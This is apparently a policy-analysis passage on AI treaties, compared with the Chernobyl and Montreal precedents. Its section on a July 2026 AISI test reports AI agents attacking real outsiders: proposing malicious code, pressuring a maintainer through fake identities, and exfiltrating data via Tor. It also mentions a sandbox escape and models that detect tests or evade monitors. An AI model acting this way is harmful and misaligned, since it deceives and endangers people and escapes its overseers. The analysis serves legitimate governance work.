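### Were the Chernobyl conventions legitimate?

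The next table applies the same five tests to both precedents. The tests concern the right to make the rules rather than public opinion, because there seems to be no survey of what the public thinks of either precedent.

| Test | Chernobyl conventions | Montreal adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Who was present? | Experts from 62 states, then a conference open to all IAEA members | A meeting open to all parties, with proposals sent six months ahead |
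| Who could refuse? | Any state | No party alone, once the others had adopted the adjustment |
| What reasons were public? | Delegates' statements in IAEA records | Expert assessments, on which adjustments must be based |
| Can governments revise the rules? | Yes, but they have not changed the scope since 1986 | Yes, and they have done so in seven rounds |
| Did the rules work? | Partly | Mostly |

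The conventions were legitimate, mainly because no state had to accept them. A government that found the talks rushed could take as long as it liked to ratify, or stay out, and the conventions impose no trade bans on non-parties. About half of the IAEA's members were absent from the summer talks, but this is much less serious than it would have been if the experts had been writing rules for every state.

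The negotiators were reasonably open about their main compromise, the article on nuclear weapons. The chairman worked it out in private consultations, but the delegations then put their reasons and objections on record.

The conventions do worse on revision and results. After forty years, governments can no longer blame the hurry of 1986 for the missing reporting threshold. Its absence lets down people living downwind, who could not refuse anything themselves. But under Buchanan and Keohane's test of comparative benefit, the conventions must be compared with a realistic alternative, which in 1986 was probably voluntary guidelines. The conventions improved on those by giving the IAEA clear tasks and governments at least some duties.

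### Were the Montreal adjustments legitimate?

Adjustments need a stronger justification, because the parties use them to make new rules for states that can't refuse. Buchanan and Keohane's doubts about how freely weak states join the WTO also apply to the Protocol, because its trade bans put pressure on states to join. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, so neither had a vote on the first adjustments in 1990, and both had to accept them.

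However, the procedure does very well at making reasons public and allowing rules to be revised. Companies and environmental groups can read the assessments and dispute them before the parties decide. The parties can tighten a limit that turns out to be too weak or loosen one that is too strict, and they have done both. Later deadlines and the Multilateral Fund also make it fairer to hold developing countries to rules they can't refuse. The results are good too, although adjustments are only partly responsible for the recovery of the ozone layer.

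The seven rounds of adjustments were therefore legitimate, and on stronger grounds than the treaty's voting rule alone. The parties acted by consensus, so any party at the meeting could have objected and forced a vote. This is close to Scharpf's account of how the EU makes up for weak input legitimacy.

An adjustment imposed by vote would be harder to defend. Its supporters could still cite the evidence, the majorities required in both groups of countries, and the outvoted state's consent in advance. Those arguments might be enough against a rich country protecting one of its manufacturers, but they would be much less convincing against a poor country that had no affordable substitute and had not received the money it needed to comply.

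## How quickly do proposed AI agreements expect to be made and changed?

The Council of Europe has produced the first binding treaty on AI, but it does not limit how capable AI systems may become. Researchers have proposed agreements that would. Under some of them, officials could change the rules within hours, whereas an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol takes at least 14 months. The proposals cover in much less detail how states would accept the rules in the first place.

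### Where AI diplomacy stands in December 2026

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. The convention is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Ten parties signed on the first day, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union (Eunews, 2024). Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). By then only the European Union had ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026.

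The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, according to the Council of Europe. The European Union is not a member, so its ratification doesn't count towards the three. Starting from the June count, four more ratifications in December 2026 would bring the convention into force in April 2027. This pace is slow compared with the Chernobyl conventions but not unusual, since the convention has been open for 27 months, less than the median wait for ratification in Mazzega's data.

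Britain wants a broader agreement in 2027, when it chairs the G20, a group of major economies. Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised in September 2026 to use the chair to broker a global deal, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. In November he called it the "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

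- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the government, is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham's office did not say whether the compact would be legally binding. G20 leaders normally issue declarations, which are not legally binding. Whether the compact is binding also matters within Britain, because the government is putting international agreement ahead of a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

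Krasodomski (2026) points out in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that the compact needs the United States and China to join. The United States has signed the Council of Europe convention but not ratified it, and China does not appear among the signatories in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) judged in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to halt AI development. A year later, Finke (2026) still described efforts towards an agreement as at a very early stage in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. The general principle of human control over AI may not be the obstacle, since a Chinese diplomat had already stressed it at the UN in 2023. Governments find it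 much easier to endorse that principle than to accept limits that others can check.

### How long would a first agreement take?

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes drafting the necessary treaties in a month. He sketched the plan in a work-in-progress note for Forethought, a research organisation:

1. Governments define in advance a threshold for the start of an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI makes technology advance far faster than before.
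2. A panel of leading experts decides when AI has crossed the threshold, using AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic indicators as guidelines.
3. The United States pauses frontier AI development for one month, as it promised beforehand.
4. Countries that verifiably pause too can send delegates to a convention, which drafts the treaties.

The treaties would cover subjects including limits on AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the protection of democracy and the rights of digital beings. MacAskill thinks the United States would probably still make the final decisions, and compares its role to the one it played in writing the UN Charter. He leaves open how delegates would vote and how governments would later change the treaties.

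He argues for waiting until the threshold because politicians would find it easier to act on a definite event than on a gradual trend, more of them would take the danger seriously by then, and better AI systems could help with the drafting. The United States could also pause without losing its lead if that lead were longer than a month. He considers regulating these subjects right away the most compelling alternative, but expects a planned convention to encourage people to draft rules beforehand, as often happens with national constitutions.

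A lot depends on that preparation. In 1986 experts needed nearly four weeks to draft two short treaties based on existing guidelines, while MacAskill's convention would also have to deal with problems that nobody has thought of yet. A month of talks would produce only texts, and states could take years to consent to them unless the drafters allowed consent by signature or provisional application. MacAskill acknowledges that the plan would not help if AI took off within days or weeks. To reduce the delay before the convention meets, he suggests agreeing in advance that the pause would start as soon as AI crosses the threshold.

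In 2023, Oliver Guest, a researcher on AI governance, gave a much longer estimate of about four years to reach a signed agreement, with a 90 per cent range of two to eight years. The agreement, between the United States, its allies and China, would ban large training runs likely to produce powerful AI with the wrong goals. Inspections and activity logs on chips would show whether countries complied. Guest counted the time from a "risk awareness moment", when concern among policymakers and the public is high enough to make extreme measures possible.

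The estimate starts from the time that governments took to negotiate earlier agreements:

| Earlier agreements | Weight | Average negotiating time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia | 10% | 3.4 |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 |
| Richer countries' agreements with the IAEA on nuclear inspections | 20% | 9.4 |
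| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 |

The weighted average is 4.5 years. Guest shortened it mainly because frightened governments would hurry. Without the inspection agreements, the average would be 3.3 years. Those agreements are arguably the weakest comparison, since each one put an existing treaty into practice.

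Guest also estimated a 70 per cent chance that, within six months of signature, the agreement would be in force or countries would mostly be following it informally. Ratification alone usually takes much longer, so this estimate assumes that governments would act before they ratify.

In a follow-up, the Bristol AI Safety Centre first guessed that negotiations would take only one to two years, but then adopted Guest's estimate of four because Guest had researched the question more thoroughly. It added six to twelve months for putting oversight into practice, or perhaps one to three months with preparation. Together, these estimates suggest about five years from alarm to working inspections. The centre estimated at least a 40 per cent chance that this would be soon enough. All of these figures are largely personal judgement and are presented that way.

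Governments could save time by agreeing on only part of the deal first. In the 1985 ozone convention, they promised research and cooperation, and they added binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke argues that AI develops too fast for that order. He would have governments set limits at once and decide later when to lift them. Scher and colleagues describe a more traditional sequence as one possible path, beginning with transparency and confidence-building between the United States and China.

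*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* advises against starting with smaller steps, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand. The draft accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, would lead to human extinction.

That draft shares much of its text with the one by Scher and colleagues. Both give each country 120 days from entry into force to move all but small clusters of AI chips into declared facilities, which is faster than the Bristol estimate for oversight. Both also set out inspections in detail, but neither has an article on ratification, usually the slowest step, or on how many states must join before the agreement enters into force.

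### Who could change the limits?

Both drafts limit the computation that developers may use to train an AI system, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, governments would have to lower the limit from 10²⁴ to about 10²³ within two years to keep the same capability out of reach. Both drafts also restrict research to slow this trend, but the limit would probably still need frequent changes.

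*Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a different approach, in which AI chips have an extra processor that enforces rules on how their owners may use them. States would change the rules by approving software updates. The table compares this approach with the two drafts and Finke's proposal.

| Proposal | Who can change what | Vote | Speed | Can a state refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | A secretariat and a 15-member council can change limits and definitions | Majority of council members voting | Immediately in an emergency, otherwise after 24 hours without consensus | Only by withdrawing, with 12 months' notice |
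| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China can change the whole agreement | Both must agree | Immediately in an emergency, otherwise as soon as both agree | Those two can, but others must withdraw, with 12 months' notice |
| Finke | The parties can agree on conditions for relaxing the limits | All parties, or a chosen group | After five years | Yes, or it can withdraw with 4 months' notice |
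| Aarne and Petrie | Selected states can change the rules in the chips | All must sign, but a majority can extend the old rules | Every three months, for example | Only the selected states can |

In the draft agreement from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, the secretariat of a new international agency "may change specific definitions and implementation methods" if a majority of its executive council agrees. In urgent cases, the agency's head can immediately change the training limit, the size at which a chip cluster requires monitoring, or the boundaries of banned research. Such a change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The council has 24 hours to look for consensus before it votes.

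The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats on this council, and the parties elect ten other members. No member has a veto, which makes decisions faster but removes a protection that powerful states usually demand. Ten members make a quorum, so as few as six votes can change the limits for every party. The ten elected members could meet and decide without any of the permanent ones.

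The voting rules are also slightly odd, because exempting a particular activity from the limit, such as training medical AI, takes two thirds of the council, while raising the limit for everybody takes only a simple majority. A government that failed to win an exemption could try to raise the limit instead, if the secretariat was willing to propose that.

Amending the main text is much harder. A third of the parties must support considering an amendment, and then every party must accept it. If the council recommends the amendment, a party that stays silent for 90 days is treated as accepting it, but a single rejection still blocks it for everyone. Under the shipping convention SOLAS, by contrast, a government that objects to an amendment normally exempts only itself.

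Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that two governments could change by themselves. Its executive council initially consists of the United States and China, and amendments "become effective upon consensus of the Executive Council". Other parties can recommend changes, but the council doesn't have to adopt them. The two governments could therefore rewrite even the main articles for every other party without further ratification. The three original parties to the Partial Test Ban Treaty can each veto amendments too, but they can't amend that treaty without other parties' support.

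The reasoning is that an agreement is easiest to adapt when few states have to approve changes, and that the United States and China matter most because they lead in AI. Requiring consensus is also meant to make the limits hard to weaken under short-term pressure, but it makes them equally hard to tighten. If China wanted to lower the training limit and the United States did not, the old limit would stay, and any emergency change would end within 30 days.

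The same difference affects everyday decisions. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors from both the United States and China must approve each medium-sized training run in writing. Under the other draft, a run may go ahead if the agency hasn't responded within 30 days, though the agency can extend that period as often as it likes. That draft also lets a majority approve inspections of suspected secret sites, while the draft by Scher and colleagues requires consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory.

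A state that dislikes a change has little chance of escaping it under either draft. It may withdraw only if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and it must give up or disable its large chip clusters during the 12 months' notice. After leaving, it could still face sanctions, sabotage or military strikes if others had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. A state that joined would therefore be consenting in advance to much more than it does under the Montreal Protocol, especially if it were outside the council of two.

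### What happens if governments can't agree?

If governments can't agree to change the limits, they stay in place under the draft by Scher and colleagues but could end under Finke's proposal. Finke's agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These would cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Since an extension also needs agreement, a single government could presumably end the limits by refusing both the conditions and an extension. Finke suggests that the parties could instead name a smaller group whose agreement would be enough.

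Finke accepts easier exits because governments may change their minds about AI quickly, and a government that can't leave may break the rules. He bases the four-month notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. Members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. Among 86 international agreements in an earlier study, about 28 per cent had notice periods of four months or less. If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw. He also sees a weakness in fixed end dates, because AI companies that expect the limits to expire can spend the last months preparing to expand.

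If rules are built into chips, a deadlock over updating them could stop the chips from working. In the basic version that Aarne and Petrie describe, each update needs a digital signature from every approving state and expires after a set time, such as three months. A chip locks if it hasn't received a new update by then. Chip owners therefore can't ignore a new rule, but a single state could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. To prevent this, the system could let a majority of the approving states extend the old rules.

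Aarne and Petrie expect the approving states to be a few major powers or blocs, though smaller states could share one signature. Requiring every signature protects each state from rules aimed against it, such as one that slows down a type of chip used mainly in that country. But the state most willing to take risks then determines how strict the rules can be. The alternative is to require only *k* of *n* votes. A state can then block a change alone only if it has more than *n* − *k* votes, which means at least six if a change needs 10 of 15. Because a state with fewer votes could be overruled, Aarne and Petrie think major powers would insist on a veto, although some might accept majority rule if they feared that another state would become too powerful.

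The rule for extensions is just as hard to design. If one signature were enough to extend the rules, a state could publicly approve stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. If extensions needed two of three signatures, any two states could threaten to withhold theirs until the third gave in. A fallback set of rules could make a deadlock less harmful by letting chips continue ordinary work but not AI research. Aarne and Petrie expect this to be too difficult for early versions of the technology.

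They also consider an agreement whose rules could only be loosened. Governments would start with a strict ban on large computing tasks and gradually permit the ones they considered safe. States wouldn't have to fear stricter rules later, so it would matter less which of them could outvote the others. But governments couldn't tighten the rules if a task they had permitted turned out to be dangerous.

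## Would the Chernobyl and Montreal procedures work for AI?

An AI agreement could require governments to warn each other when an AI system does something dangerous, as the Notification Convention does for nuclear accidents. It could also let them tighten limits on AI development without ratifying each change, as the Montreal Protocol does for ozone-depleting chemicals. The duty to report is easier to copy, although wording as narrow as the 1986 convention's could miss serious incidents. To tighten limits, governments need a quantity they can measure, and AI companies still disagree about what it should be.

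### The British test incident of July 2026

In July 2026 an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, attacked a real software project during a test by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 test runs, in 10 of which agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, took 17 of them, and an OpenAI model took the other two.

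In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code for a public project on GitHub, a platform where programmers share software. It then used fake identities it had created to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also tried to get other people to run harmful files. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it considered several cases to have come close.

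This activity began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped all the runs within an hour. The incident was public by 6 August, when Dunton (2026) reported it in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

### Would a reporting duty have covered it?

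Under the Notification Convention, a state must report a release of radioactive material that may cross a border and could affect safety in another country. An AI treaty would need its own definition of a release, and whether Britain would have had to report depends on that definition.

| Possible trigger | Does it cover the July incident? |
|---|---|
| An AI system escapes its test environment | No. AISI had given the agents internet access, and none broke out |
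| An AI system causes serious harm in another country | No. AISI found no real-world harm |
| An AI system could have caused serious harm in another country | Arguably. The agent tried to corrupt public software but failed |
| An AI system attacks or deceives outsiders without authorisation | Yes |

The last trigger fits this case best, but a treaty would probably need the first one too. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a training sandbox. Governments would want to hear about such an escape even if the agent had harmed nobody.

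Requiring an effect across borders would exclude very little, since people in many countries use platforms like GitHub. The third trigger has the same weakness as the 1986 text, because Britain would be the first to judge whether its own test could have mattered elsewhere. The fourth leaves less room for judgement but might produce too many trivial reports, because companies run far more agents than AISI does. Drafters could require immediate notice only when an agent tries to break into or corrupt an outside system, and a periodic summary of everything else.

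The 1986 rule of reporting the basic facts at once and sending updates later would work well. AISI knew within hours that something serious had happened, but on 23 October it was still publishing its analysis of why Mythos 5 had acted this way. A treaty that required an explanation in the first report would delay the warning.

### Who would detect incidents, and who would be told?

Foreign monitoring stations detected the fallout from Chernobyl and the ruthenium cloud of 2017, but AI incidents leave no such trace in the air. The GitHub maintainer could see that the code was suspicious, but probably not that it came from a British government test. Even AISI didn't learn of the attack until three days after it began, through general security monitoring, because it had no system for watching the tests as they ran. Other governments would therefore depend almost entirely on the records and honesty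 of whoever was running the AI.

Outside inspectors could reduce that dependence. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk staff, and that they will report incidents. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, includes embedded evaluators among his principles for AI legislation (Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A treaty could go further and let evaluators notify other governments directly, which would help if the home government chose to stay silent.

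No international body has the IAEA's role for AI. The EU's AI Act and a 2025 Californian law require large developers to make reports, but these go to European and Californian authorities. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that no existing institution looks well suited to handling a global AI crisis, and recommends giving national AI institutes formal crisis-response roles and building back-channels between experts in different countries. The July incident shows a drawback of relying on the institutes, because AISI, which received the reports, was also the source of the incident. AISI disclosed it openly, but a more secretive institute might not.

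Governments could start without a new agency. Each could name a contact point that is always available, as the Notification Convention requires, and notify affected states directly. An AI treaty should also require states to warn affected companies, because in July the parties that needed to act were GitHub and its users.

### Would states exclude military systems again?

The Chernobyl and Montreal procedures would almost certainly work for AI. However, Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rivals can't trust mutual limits on military capabilities. In 1986, the United States refused to accept even a duty to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

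Such an exclusion would do more damage in an AI treaty. The drafters of 1986 could cover reactors and leave out warheads because the two are different objects, but the same AI model can write business software and search for weaknesses in an enemy's network. A government could therefore avoid reporting an accident by calling the work military. It might also fear that reporting that an AI agent had slipped malicious code into foreign software would look like admitting to a cyberattack, because a hostile intelligence service would do the same thing.

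The July test measured hacking ability, which governments treat as a matter of national security. If the treaty exempted all national security activities, Britain could have kept the incident to itself. If it exempted only armed forces and intelligence agencies, Britain would still have had to report the incident, because AISI belongs to its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The compromise of 1986 was an optional article backed by public promises. Governments could repeat it for the exempted systems, but only Britain put its earlier promise into a formal declaration when it ratified.

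### What could governments limit instead of tonnes?

A tonne of CFC-11 is the same in every country, does roughly the same damage wherever it escapes, and leaves traces scientists can measure in the air. Nobody has found an equally good measure of AI. The table compares the main candidates.

| Measure | When a developer knows it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | Before training | Better methods need less of it |
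| Perplexity | During the first stage of training | Misses what the model learns later |
| Scores on capability tests | After training | A model may recognise the test and behave differently |
| Share of AI research done by AI | Afterwards, from company records | The evidence is hard to interpret |

The draft treaties from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and Scher and colleagues limit computation. Inspectors can count chips, but the count is becoming a worse guide to capability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that laws on advanced AI largely assume that larger training runs produce more capable models, while companies were already turning to other methods. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, has since said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far less, according to 机器之心's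 *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These include models that advanced the frontier, so a limit of 10²⁶ would have allowed them.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different measure on 22 November 2026. Language models first learn by predicting text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gave the *n* tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

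log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69. Its perplexity would be 2, equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.70. He also expects models to get better at detecting when they are being evaluated.

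He proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One milestone could be a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed the idea. They want the limits to loosen as safety methods improve, but only after proof of adequate safeguards at each step. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A treaty would have to settle all of this, whereas the Montreal Protocol set its first limits in the original text.

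### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own scores, but argued that perplexity has three drawbacks as a limit.

A perplexity limit would miss what a model learns after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning to reward it for solving problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining results, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a better perplexity than o3 but a lower capability score (137 against 149), so a perplexity limit would have stopped the less capable model first. OpenAI's figures support Kaplan on this point. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points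 out that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

Kaplan also thinks developers could cheat with almost no downside, by changing the training so that a model's perplexity looks worse without making the model weaker. A limit on pretraining would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce AI that acts against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies held back by a limit could use the time to find better training methods.

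Even honestly reported scores are hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total uncertainty of 90 units. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, they score 0.69 and 0.50 per token. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would fix this. Developers would also need to use the same test text, but OpenAI used its internal source code, which it can hardly share with competitors.

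Kaplan wants developers to track three things besides perplexity, namely capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A treaty could set limits on several measures and stop any model that crosses one of them. In Kaplan's example, o3 would have crossed a capability limit of 145 even if it had not crossed a perplexity limit. But developers can measure capability only after training a model, so perplexity would still be useful for stopping a training run early.

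Governments would have to name these measures in the original treaty. If they copied the Montreal rule that adjustments cover only substances already controlled, adding a measure later would need an amendment and years of ratification. But they could allow adjustments to change how much weight each measure carries, as the Montreal parties can with the weights of chemicals.

### How far behind would a limit be?

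A Montreal adjustment takes at least 14 months from proposal to binding limit. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the best score has recently risen by about 14 points a year. By the time a limit took effect, the best score would have risen by

14 × 14/12 ≈ 16 points.

On Anthropic's index, which seems to use a similar scale, that is roughly the distance between GPT-4o and o1.

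If the best model scored 170 and governments proposed a limit of 175, developers would exceed it in a little over four months, ten months before it became binding. To stay ahead, governments would have to propose a limit of at least 187, and so regulate models that nobody had built or tested. It is also harder to recover from a late limit on AI than from a late limit on CFCs. Once a CFC limit takes effect, factories can stop adding to the damage, but a model trained before an AI limit takes effect continues to exist, and if its developer has published it, nobody can recall every copy.

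The next table shows how faster procedures would reduce the gap. The two-week and two-month periods are invented, and the one-day procedure resembles the emergency powers in the draft treaties.

| Procedure | Time to take effect | Points behind | What governments give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, if a proposal just misses the deadline for a yearly meeting | 26 months | 30 | Nothing |
| Montreal at its fastest | 14 months | 16 | Nothing |
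| The same, with the depositary's notice sent at once | 12 months | 14 | Almost nothing |
| One month's notice and one month before taking effect | 2 months | 2 | Time for parliaments and small ministries to study the proposal |
| Pre-agreed trigger | 2 weeks to confirm it | 0.5 | The chance to decide once they know the circumstances |
| Temporary emergency measure | 1 day | Less than 0.1 | Control over the first decision |

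These figures are based on steady progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. At 20 points a year, the 14-month gap would be 23 points. Progress also comes in jumps. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that Anthropic, with Claude Mythos Preview, made as much progress in two months as would normally take half a year. Public scores also lag behind the best models, because companies test models internally before releasing them. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic disclosed three unreleased models in December, and that the newest was well ahead of its best public one.

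A temporary measure can be adopted quickly, but it needs a permanent procedure that is nearly as quick. If a measure lapses after 30 days and the permanent limit takes 14 months to adopt, the council would have to renew the measure more than a dozen times, and it would hardly be temporary. With a two-month procedure, one or two renewals would be enough.

Pre-agreed triggers seem the best option. Governments would write the trigger and its consequence into the treaty, for instance that developers must pause if a model exceeds a certain score before a stated safeguard exists. Parliaments could examine the rule before ratification, which would give them more control than a two-month procedure. But whoever certifies that a model has met the trigger would gain a lot of power, and the trigger wouldn't cover dangers its drafters didn't foresee.

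Another option is a standstill, under which developers may not exceed a proposed limit while governments consider it. The delay would then do little harm, but one government could halt its rivals simply by proposing a limit. Requiring a third of the parties to support the proposal first would make this harder.

### The case for and against transfer

Supporters can point out that few companies develop the most capable AI. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Most of the leading developers are in the United States or China, so an agreement could matter even if few states joined. Both OpenAI and Anthropic are asking for common limits, so governments would not start out facing resistance from the whole industry.

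Opponents can reply that having only two essential governments is little help if those two won't agree. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States sees no reason to restrain its companies through a treaty when it can regulate them at home, and that China can't accept outside access to confidential models and training processes. Supporters can point out that Washington and Moscow agreed on a partial test ban in 1963 and on the Chernobyl conventions in 1986, despite the Cold War. But these agreements did little to restrict either country's weapons programme. They are therefore much better precedents for a reporting duty than for limits on the kinds of AI that each government hopes will give it a military advantage.

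Secrecy is a problem even between friendly organisations. Anthropic invited the evaluation group METR to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. An inspector from a rival country would presumably see less. But METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. A treaty inspector would often need to publish only whether a model was within the limit. Rival governments would have to trust the inspector, which might require a joint team.

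The Montreal parties had also agreed to use assessments from expert panels. The UN now has an independent scientific panel on AI, but governments have not agreed to base limits on its findings, and Pachocki and Kaplan's disagreement suggests that the panel would struggle to choose a measure. Supporters can answer that governments should do this work before a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend preparing treaty texts, red lines and monitoring tools now, so that governments can use them quickly after an AI disaster. Similar preparation helped in 1986, though it would not create the political will to sign.

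The hardest objection to answer is that a government could gain enormously by breaking limits on AI. Secretly building far more capable AI might give a country a lasting advantage over its rivals, a much larger gain than it could get from secretly making and selling CFCs. Trade bans look like a weak deterrent against that. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes for CFCs, but an AI company that stops at a limit has no equally valuable product to switch to.

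Supporters can reply that the advantage is worthless if nobody can control the AI. In an invented example, a government expects to gain 100 units from breaking the limit if it keeps control of its AI and to lose 300 if it doesn't. It then expects to benefit from breaking the limit only if it thinks the chance of losing control is below 25 per cent. Sanctions worth 20 units would lower that threshold to 20 per cent, which wouldn't deter a government that puts the chance at 10 per cent and wouldn't be needed to deter one that puts it at 30 per cent.

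If the stakes are anything like this, the success of a Montreal-style limit depends less on its penalties than on whether the American and Chinese governments both believe that AI could escape their control. A reporting duty could influence that belief, because each government would learn about incidents like the one in July at the other's laboratories as well as its own.
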